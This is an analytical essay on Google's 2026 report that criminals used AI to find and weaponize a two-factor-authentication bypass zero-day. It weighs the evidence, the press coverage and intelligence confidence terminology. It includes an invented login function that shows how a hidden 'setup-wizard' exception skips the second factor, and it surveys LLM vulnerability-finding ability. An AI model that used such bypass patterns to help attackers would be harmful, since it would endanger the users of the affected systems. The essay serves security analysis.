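An LLM can't explain a secret flaw in a docstring without knowing about it, but it could have learned about the flaw from a prompt written by one of the criminals. The docstring would then read much the same as if the LLM had found the flaw itself.

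Evidence that AI wrote the exploit also makes it somewhat more likely that AI found the flaw, because criminals who let an LLM write their exploit are probably more likely than others to have asked one to search for flaws. Nobody seems to have measured how often criminals who use an LLM for one task also use it for the other.

### What Google said about discovery

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) claims in its main text that AI supported both the "discovery and weaponization" of the flaw. The heading above the case is blunter: "Cyber Crime Threat Actors Discover and Weaponize Zero-Day Using AI". GTIG writes in the figure caption that the criminals used AI to "identify and exploit" the flaw, and its appendix of attackers' techniques includes "the identification of 2FA bypass vulnerability" as an example of AI-assisted work.

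Google claimed less in its short announcement of the report, writing only that it believed the exploit "was developed with AI", which leaves open who or what found the flaw. The report's main sentence may also have changed. *Google: Criminal hackers used AI to find, weaponize software flaw* (Pan, 2026) quoted it that week with the words "likely leveraged an AI model", but a later copy of GTIG's report has no "likely".

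CyberScoop, which interviewed GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, published a different account on the same day. It reported that GTIG was fairly confident the group was "using AI in a meaningful way throughout the entire process", but that GTIG had "yet to determine if the technology also discovered the vulnerability".

The heading and caption in GTIG's own report imply that GTIG knew the criminals had found the flaw with AI, but CyberScoop's article implies that it didn't know. Perhaps GTIG was confident that AI had helped with the search but unsure whether AI had found the flaw. The word "support" allows for that, but the appendix and caption contain no such reservation, and Google doesn't seem to have explained the difference. The stylistic signs don't show that AI helped with the search either.

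The sentence in CyberScoop is the reporter's paraphrase, not a quotation from Hultquist. The article also wrongly says the flaw affected a Python script, when the script was the exploit. Still, GTIG's report contains nothing like the reservation, so the reporter presumably got it from the interview. It also made the story less dramatic, so it is probably an accurate account of what GTIG knew that day.

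Most readers would have missed the distinction between finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Vicens and Tabahriti of Reuters wrote that, according to Google, hackers had used AI to uncover the flaw. Insurance Business' *Google warns* called this "the first confirmed case of its kind". Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) gave both versions. Its opening sentence said criminals may have used AI to discover and weaponize the flaw, but a few lines later it said they had joined forces to identify the bug and "then used AI-assisted code".

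The bigger claim that reporters repeated was already in Google's heading. Hultquist may not have thought the distinction very important. He wrote on LinkedIn, according to Insurance Business, that "the details of this event are not as important as the evidence" that attackers were now using AI.

### The argument from the type of flaw

The only published reason to think that an LLM found the flaw is the kind of flaw it was. GTIG supplies the premises and leaves the conclusion to the reader:

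1. The flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic.
2. Automatic scanners and fuzzers, which are tools that feed programs random input, miss such flaws.
3. LLMs are good at finding them.
4. So an LLM probably found this one.

Google hasn't published the flaw, but this invented login function has one of the same general kind:

```python
def log_in(user, password, code, source):
    if not password_is_correct(user, password):
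        return "denied"
    if source == "setup-wizard":   # only our installer sends this
        return "welcome"
    if not code_is_correct(user, code):
        return "denied"
    return "welcome"
```

The programmer assumed that only the installer would send the words "setup-wizard". Nothing enforces that, so anyone with a stolen password can send them too and skip entering the code from the phone.

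A fuzzer would be unlikely to guess those words. Even if it did, it would get an ordinary "welcome" instead of a crash, so it would have nothing to report. A scanner that reads the code without running it usually looks for known dangerous patterns, such as a visitor's text going straight into a database command. This function has no such pattern. To see the problem, a reader has to know that the phone code is meant to be required.

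The first premise rests on Google's word, and there is little reason to doubt it. The second is true of ordinary tools but not all tools. *Antaeus* (2026), which applies LLMs to logic flaws in whole code collections, cites work from as early as 2010 on detecting such flaws automatically in web applications. GTIG itself qualifies the third premise, writing that leading LLMs still "struggle to navigate complex enterprise authorization logic". A single built-in exception like the one above is much simpler than that, so the premise probably holds for the May flaw.

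The argument fails at its last step because it ignores the possibility that a person found the flaw. The chip designer Arm makes nearly the same point as GTIG, that scanners can't always detect subtle logic flaws because somebody has to know how the code is meant to behave. Arm then adds, "which is why engineers step in during code review". Ruling out scanners and fuzzers makes it more likely that an LLM found the flaw, but also that a person did.

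Suppose that attackers have 100 secret flaws, found in the following ways. The numbers are invented.

| Found by | All flaws | Logic flaws among them |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers and scanners | 50 | 0 |
| People reading code | 40 | 12 |
| LLMs | 10 | 3 |

LLMs found 10% of all the flaws and 3 of the 15 logic flaws, or 20%. Learning that a flaw is a logic flaw therefore doubles the chance that an LLM found it, but a person is still four times as likely to have found it. Even if six of the LLMs' ten flaws were logic flaws instead of three, their share would rise only to 6 of 18, or a third. The conclusion would follow only if LLMs were already finding a large share of attackers' secret flaws, or if logic flaws made up a far larger share of what LLMs find than of what people find.

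Four months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published relevant data in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). According to Help Net Security, half of the flaws that GTIG thought AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. GTIG describes the May flaw only as a way around two-factor authentication. If it doesn't also let an attacker run code remotely, its type is slight evidence against AI having discovered it, since flaws that don't allow this make up 50% of the probable AI discoveries and 74% of the others.

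That comparison is weak evidence, because GTIG thinks the difference largely reflects which software research programs tell their AI agents to examine, and criminals choose their own targets. But it does compare flaws found by AI with flaws found by other means, which is the comparison needed to support the argument. GTIG's May report mainly compares LLMs with fuzzers and scanners.

Attackers were also obtaining zero-days long before May. GTIG counted an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025, but the May case was the first in which it believed someone had used AI to develop the exploit. Some earlier attackers may have used LLMs without GTIG noticing. Even so, AI isn't needed to explain how a prominent criminal group got a secret flaw, especially as the group could have bought it from whoever found it.

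### Two opposite readings

Davi Ottenheimer argues in *Mark of the Prompt*, on his security blog flyingpenguin, that the signs GTIG cites show only that "someone formatted the output cleanly", much as a typewriter makes a neater manuscript than a pen without doing the writing. He calls the flaw "bread and butter stuff" for anyone who reviews login code, and says that if fuzzers and scanners miss such flaws, humans have always been the ones finding them.

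Ottenheimer's argument is strongest on how the flaw was found. A skilled intruder who reads open-source login code for a living would look for exceptions to the second check early on, and could have found this one in an afternoon. A chatbot could then have written the script without helping to find the flaw. Ottenheimer allows that LLMs may make human researchers faster, but sees them as one more in a long line of tools that includes fuzzers and decompilers.

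He is less convincing on writing. Inventing a severity score and writing a tutorial about a flaw that nobody else knew of go beyond formatting. Humans "always" found such flaws partly because, until recently, no LLM could, so that history doesn't show who found one in 2026. If the flaw was so easy to see, it is a little odd that nobody had reported it in a popular tool whose code anyone could read. An LLM may have had an advantage here even over a better human reviewer, because it can read every file of a dull program for little money.

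Ryan Hurst draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, he calls the flaw "a real find" and writes that the model did "discovery work that previously required a competent human auditor". He thinks the attackers failed later, in weaponization, because they kept a script that still looked like a tutorial, and that they trusted it because it looked like a real exploit.

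Hurst takes the claim that AI found the flaw from GTIG's report and doesn't argue for it separately, but a case can be made for it. The criminals left an invented score in their exploit, so they probably hadn't read it closely, and they seem unlikely to have read thousands of lines of somebody else's login code. If they depended on an LLM to write the exploit, they may well have depended on it for the harder task of finding the flaw. The errors that SiliconANGLE reported in their implementation are consistent with this. So is a test described in the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), in which AI agents knew the steps of an attack on a website but often failed to produce commands that worked on real targets.

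But GTIG described several criminals working together, so an expert could have found the flaw and a less careful partner could have had an LLM write the script. That would explain the errors equally well. An expert might also have left the docstrings in, since they don't interfere with the attack. Hultquist described the group as having a strong record of mass exploitation, which makes it likely that somebody in it was competent.

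Ottenheimer's explanation needs fewer assumptions about discovery, and Hurst's fits what LLMs could do by then. Neither writer had any evidence about how the flaw was found.

### What LLMs could find in 2026

By the time of GTIG's report, LLMs could already find unknown flaws, including logic flaws. A month earlier, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had described a new Anthropic model as strikingly capable at security work. According to a summary on daily.dev, the model found logic bugs in cryptography libraries, the shared code that other programs use to protect data. Anthropic gave the model first to organizations that protect critical infrastructure, and Google thought the criminals had most likely used something else.

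Older systems had also found new flaws. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, AgentFuzz found 34 across 20 popular open-source applications. PropertyGPT found 12 in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. It first had an LLM write formal rules that a contract should obey, so that the programmer's intentions could be checked. This is close to how GTIG says LLMs handle a contradiction like the one in May.

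Attackers were also interested in logic flaws. GTIG saw some of them experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contained more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases from WooYun, a Chinese platform where researchers reported flaws between 2010 and 2016. GTIG says the add-on helps a model find logic flaws it might otherwise miss. This suggests that attackers could get useful help with such flaws and that LLMs were less reliable without the add-on. The cases also predate modern LLMs, which supports Ottenheimer's point about who used to find such flaws.

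The security consultancy SRLabs, however, reports that AI review tools still struggle to work out which rules a program must never break, and that an expert has to check almost everything they produce. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may remember a published flaw instead of finding it. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark for flaws in business logic, is named for this problem. In the May case, an LLM would have had no published account of the flaw to remember.

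GTIG's September study shows what attackers were doing more widely, and it doesn't suggest that AI had given them a large new supply of secret flaws. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives the monthly averages:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 3 |
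| Already public (the difference) | 2.5 | 7 | 4.5 |

Flaws that were already public account for about three-fifths of the growth. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, quotes GTIG's conclusion that the growth came from fast attacks on high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Help Net Security reported from the same study that zero-days jumped to 22 in August. But the other seven months averaged about nine, hardly more than in 2025.

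Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam offered ITPro two explanations for the small rise. Either AI wasn't mature enough to find important zero-days at scale, or it was finding them and spies and brokers were keeping them secret. He thought the second less likely. The results from Claude Mythos Preview make the first hard to accept for AI in general, but it may have been true of the models criminals could get. Criminals also had an easier option in flaws that already have a fix. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* relays GTIG's explanation that LLMs are especially effective with these flaws because the attacker can concentrate on the old and new code, the release notes and published research. The search for a zero-day is much broader.

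GTIG described exploit_agent in November, but it isn't a close parallel to the May case because it worked from fixes, and the May flaw didn't have one yet.

In one case in the September study, finding the flaw was clearly separate from weaponizing it. An AI research agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of the public announcement. The AI was working for the defenders, and the attackers only had to write an exploit for the published flaw. The flaw was an input-handling mistake, unlike the logic flaw in May.

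This evidence makes it plausible that an LLM found the May flaw, but it doesn't show that one did, since a competent human reviewer could also have found it. If Google named the tool, outsiders could test whether models from that time spot the flaw in the old code, but a success would show only that an LLM could have found it.

### What would settle it

To learn who found the flaw, investigators need evidence from before the script was finished, ideally the criminals' prompts. If they asked an LLM to "find a way to log in without the second factor" and it pointed to the flawed lines, that would show that the LLM had found the flaw. A prompt that already described the flaw and asked for a script would show that the LLM had only written the exploit, at least in that conversation. The LLM might have found the flaw in an earlier conversation, so investigators would want complete, dated session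 logs.

Those logs could be on the criminals' own computers or with the company that runs the model, or they may not exist. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) cites a report by the company Tenzai about a top-ranked operation that reported flaws through HackerOne and used an open-weight model, which anybody can download. If the May group ran such a model itself, no provider has the logs. Working files like those on the Recon server could substitute for the logs, because dated notes on the tool's login code would be far better evidence than any docstring.

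Earlier drafts of the exploit would help most in determining whether the LLM wrote the script or only tidied it. If investigators found a rough but working script with short names and no comments, then a tidy version from a day later, the LLM probably only cleaned it up. Drafts are less useful for determining whether AI found the flaw, because even the roughest exploit is written after the flaw is found. Notes about the flaw from before the first draft would be better, especially if they recorded how the search went.

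A suspect could say whether a person or AI found the flaw, and might be the only source if the group deleted everything. But that account would need checking against files or logs, because the suspect may want credit for finding the flaw or may prefer to blame the AI. A suspect who worked in a group may also never have known where the flaw came from.

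## What Google's "high confidence" means

Prompts and session logs would let outsiders judge the May case for themselves. Without them, readers depend on the Google Threat Intelligence Group's (GTIG's) statement that it had "high confidence". Government intelligence analysts use that phrase as a technical term that doesn't mean "very probable".

### Likelihood and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets the standards for their reports in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203. *Analytic Standards* distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable it is that something is true or will happen, while confidence is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment.

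Suppose someone has flipped a coin 10,000 times and got about 5,000 heads. They can say with high confidence that the chance of heads on the next flip is 50%. 50% is also a sensible estimate for a coin that a magician has just pulled out of a sleeve, but only with low confidence. Ten heads in a row would hardly change the estimate for the first coin but would change the estimate for the magician's coin a lot.

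American analysts express likelihood using a fixed list of terms, each with a range of probabilities. British analysts use a similar list, the "probability yardstick", in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). They also use it for events that have already happened.

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
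| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

Confidence levels do not correspond to percentages. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complicated or changeable the subject is. They also state what is still uncertain and, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence. American analysts may consider the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic, but ICD 203 does not define "high", "moderate" or "low".

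American intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers often confuse them. A 2019 paper that ODNI released five years later recounts how the rule came about (National Intelligence University, 2024). After senior officials complained about confusing statements of confidence, an ODNI deputy director told analysts in 2013 to separate them from statements of probability. The rule was added to ICD 203 in 2015, but the confusion continued.

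Likelihood and confidence are hard to separate, partly because good sources and few gaps in the evidence tend to make an analyst both surer of the outcome and more confident in the estimate. The university's researchers give the example of judging, with low confidence, that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. That judgment makes no sense because such poor evidence can't justify near certainty.

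### How Google defines its levels

ICD 203 doesn't bind Google, and GTIG doesn't define "high confidence" in its May report. The nearest thing to a definition seems to be *Suspected Attribution*, a help page for customers of the Google Threat Intelligence service. It explains how Google's analysts label a link between an attack and a known hacking group. They label it "Mandiant Confirmed", after Google's incident-response business, when they have "full confidence", "Mandiant Suspected" when they have high or moderate confidence, and "Possible Association" when they have low confidence.

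On this scale, "high" is below the top level and shares a label with "moderate". But GTIG may not have had this scale in mind, because it is for working out who carried out an attack, not whether an AI model wrote the code.

Some security companies define confidence levels more explicitly. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts an ODNI scale. High confidence generally means that researchers have consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, make few assumptions, see few gaps and little potential for deception, and have considered alternatives. Sophos warns that a high-confidence judgment might still be wrong.

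GTIG's published evidence meets only part of that description. Its analysts have the expertise, and deception is unlikely because the criminals had little to gain from planting signs of AI. But all the examples come from one script, which one team examined, and GTIG doesn't discuss alternatives, such as a person writing the exploit and a chatbot tidying it. Sophos's definition of moderate confidence, which covers information that is "credibly sourced and plausible" but not sufficiently corroborated, fits the published evidence at least as well. If GTIG defines high confidence about as strictly as Sophos does, its rating must depend heavily on unpublished evidence.

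### Three wordings of one finding

Google described its finding in three ways.

| Where | Wording | Meaning by American standards |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the report | An exploit "that we believe was developed with AI" | A judgment with no stated likelihood or confidence |
| Main text, as news outlets quoted it in May | "high confidence that the actor likely leveraged an AI model" | A 55–80% chance, with good support |
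| Main text, in a copy from June 2026 | "high confidence that the actor leveraged an AI model" | A plain assertion, with good support |

BGR's *Google Discovers The First Known Case Of Hackers Using AI* and SecurityWeek both quoted the whole sentence with "likely" in it. Pan and Daily Tribune's *Hackers exploit hidden software flaw* (2026) left out the opening clause about Gemini but also included "likely", so the word wasn't one reporter's mistake. The June copy of Google Threat Intelligence Group's report still has the date 11 May 2026 and no correction note. Google doesn't seem to have explained the change.

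By American standards, the original sentence is much weaker than the later one. "Likely" leaves a 20–45% chance that the claim is false, and an analyst who put the chance of AI use at 90% would have written "very likely". The later sentence omits the word and so gives no likelihood, and many readers will take "high confidence" to mean that GTIG was nearly certain. GTIG may not have used "likely" so strictly, since people outside intelligence agencies often add it as a general note of caution.

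The sentence also combines two claims, that AI supported the discovery of the flaw and that it supported the weaponization. Both together can't be more probable than the less probable of the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 97% chance that AI helped write the exploit and a 65% chance that it helped find the flaw. The chance that it did both is then between 62% and 65%, so the whole sentence would be "likely", even though the claim about writing the exploit would be "almost certain" by itself. The later version applies "high confidence" to both claims without accounting for this difference.

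It is also odd to have high confidence that a past event was merely likely. With the well-tested coin, the remaining doubt is about the next flip, and more evidence about earlier flips can't remove it. But the criminals either used an LLM or they didn't, so any doubt comes from gaps in GTIG's evidence, which are normally a reason for lower confidence. High confidence in a likelihood would make sense here if someone had measured a large sample of criminal scripts and found that, say, 70% of those with the same signs were AI-written, but nobody seems to have done that.

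ICD 203 would have required GTIG to split the original sentence in two. If GTIG's judgment changed after May, it would also have had to tell readers and explain the new information or reasoning behind the change. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether GTIG became more confident or only changed its wording.

### The evidence Google kept back

Google also bases its conclusion on other indicators, which John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, mentioned to The New York Times but wouldn't discuss. According to Pan, Hultquist wrote on X that there were "good reasons" for not disclosing more about the case.

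The rating depends a good deal on what those indicators are. GTIG wrote that it based its judgment on "the structure and content of these exploits". If that is the whole basis, the other indicators are also features of the criminals' code, perhaps including exploits that GTIG hasn't described. They could still be good evidence, for example if a comment revealed what somebody had asked an LLM to write. But they wouldn't include saved prompts or planning files found alongside the code, which could show what the LLM did. GTIG may have had those as well and not mentioned them, to protect a source.

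Intelligence agencies face this problem all the time. Analysts writing under ICD 203 describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including how complete the information is and whether the source had access to the facts. Google could similarly have told readers whether the other indicators were inside or outside the code. Such a general description seems unlikely to have helped the criminals.

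The best outside support for Google's finding still comes from Rob Joyce, the former National Security Agency official who got an advance look. He cautioned in the Times that AI-written code "does not announce itself", so he evidently knew that such clues may have other explanations, but he still found them compelling.

However, his comparison with a fingerprint at a crime scene slightly overstates the evidence. Examiners can match a fingerprint to one person because they have that person's prints to compare it with. Google hasn't named a model whose code it compared with the script, and many models and some people write docstrings. His opinion suggests that the evidence looks good to an expert, but he reviewed material that Google chose to show him and didn't investigate the case himself.

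In Daily Tribune's paraphrase, he thought Google had some of the best evidence so far that automated systems might be influencing actual attacks. That claim about attacks in general is broader than his remarks in the Times, which were about clues in code.

### Gemini and Mythos

Google said which models the criminals probably hadn't used, but accounts differ on how sure it was. GTIG wrote in its report that it did "not believe" Gemini was used, and didn't mention Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A spokesperson extended the statement to Mythos, according to the Bloomberg story in The Spokesman-Review. The Associated Press story, published by WTOP News as *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* (2026), has "most likely not" for both models, while CyberScoop reported that Google was "confident". Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, used the strongest wording and wrote that the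 spokesperson had "ruled out" Gemini, whereas GTIG's "not believe" leaves open the possibility that it was used.

Google can check whether Gemini was used better than anyone else can, because it could search its own records for the name of the administration tool, the flawed lines or distinctive pieces of the script. Some hackers reach Gemini through relay services that pool many accounts, which would hide their identities but not necessarily their prompts. The search could still miss evidence if Google no longer had the conversation, or if the criminals had pasted in code without naming the tool and later rewritten the answer. That may be why GTIG wrote only that it did "not believe" Gemini was used. The statement also doesn't cover Gemma, Google's family of models that anyone can download and run without leaving records at Google.

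Google must have ruled out Mythos on a different basis, because it can't search Anthropic's records. The obvious one is that Anthropic had given the model only to selected organizations, so a criminal group would have had trouble getting it. If GTIG knew that the script was older than the model, that could help too. Anthropic might also have checked its records and told Google the result, though neither company seems to have reported this.

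Even if both exclusions are right, many candidates remain, including Anthropic's other Claude models, OpenAI's models and all the models that people can run on their own computers. Google declined to say which model it suspected, if any. The exclusions are also almost no help in judging whether the criminals used AI at all, since a script that a person wrote by hand wouldn't have come from Gemini or Mythos either.

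### "Moderate confidence" about a worm

Eight months before Google's report, another team reached a similar conclusion with less confidence. Unit 42 (2025), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was investigating Shai-Hulud, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) found in npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The worm searched infected computers for passwords and access keys and published them on GitHub. If it found a key to a developer's npm account, it also copied itself into that developer's other packages. It got into hundreds of packages this way.

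The attack included a script in Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. Unit 42 judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker had used an LLM to help write the script, because it contained comments and emojis. Emojis are a fairly weak sign, since plenty of programmers put them in status messages.

GTIG had better evidence than Unit 42. It had an invented severity score as well as the docstrings, plus whatever it didn't publish, so a higher rating for the claim that AI wrote the code seems fair. But Unit 42 rated only that claim, while GTIG's high rating also covers the discovery of the flaw, for which its published evidence is much thinner. Unit 42's judgment is also easier to check, because the worm spread through public packages and Unit 42 listed the hashes of malicious files so that other companies could look for them.

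Unit 42 doesn't define "moderate" in its report, and the rating may be less carefully chosen than it looks. National Intelligence University noted that American intelligence analysts appeared to use "moderate" as a default for most of their reports, and security researchers may have the same habit. Unit 42 also dropped the rating by the end of its report, where it wrote that it had "observed the integration of AI-generated content" in the campaign.

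### How the qualifiers disappeared

Journalists did the same with Google's finding, mostly in headlines. Pan wrote in the first sentence that a criminal group "appeared to use" AI, but the headline above it is "Google: Criminal hackers used AI to find, weaponize software flaw". CyberScoop wrote in a subheading that artifacts in the code "proved AI was heavily involved", although the article includes GTIG's doubt about who or what found the flaw. SiliconANGLE had "the first confirmed case of its kind" in its opening sentence and "Google says criminals used AI" in its headline, which attributes the claim to Google but leaves out how sure Google was.

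Help Net Security managed to keep the doubt in its headline with a single word, describing the exploit as "likely built with AI".

GTIG's own heading for the case, like the news reports, leaves out the doubt and presents AI's role as a fact. Short versions like these end up in reference works. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry in its AI incident database called *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026). Its summary, which an AI model wrote, says that GTIG "identified hackers using generative AI" to develop zero-day exploits. That sentence leaves out "believe" and "high confidence" and refers to several exploits instead of one. A researcher who later counts incidents in the database could easily record the case as certain.

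### Google's interests and its access

Google has a commercial interest in how people see this case. It sells threat intelligence, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group report has a "Get a Demo" invitation near the top. The summary also promotes two of Google's AI systems, Big Sleep and CodeMender, the second of which fixes software flaws. News that a criminal group had an AI-built exploit helps Google market both systems, and Google also benefits if the AI came from another company.

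There are reasons not to make too much of this. In the same report, GTIG describes several hacking groups that did use Gemini. One of them, the China-linked APT27, used it to speed up work on software for managing a network that probably hid where its attacks came from. Google could have left those cases out if it were bent on protecting Gemini's reputation. Hultquist has also played down the novelty of AI-assisted attacks since May. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that in November he said attackers mostly weren't using groundbreaking new methods and were "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

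Google also has evidence its critics lack. GTIG has the whole script and apparently other exploits from the same campaign, and it worked with the tool's maker, so it knows exactly what the flaw was. Google's conclusion may therefore be correct even if the published signs are weak.

Google's commercial interest is more likely to affect what it emphasizes than its basic observations. Google would take a big risk by inventing docstrings or a severity score, because the tool's maker or the police may have seen the script and could contradict it. A bold heading, or a sentence that credits AI with both finding and exploiting the flaw, is much less risky and attracts more attention. So it makes sense to trust Google more about what the script contains than about how large a part AI played in the attack.

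Analysts at CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, use its *Cyber Threat Intelligence framework* to grade the reliability of a source from A to F and, separately, the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. They would presumably give Google an A or a B. They couldn't give the May finding a 1, because that grade requires confirmation by other sources and nobody else has published an analysis of the script. The best grade it could get is a 2, "probably true", which still allows CERT-EU to use it in reports.
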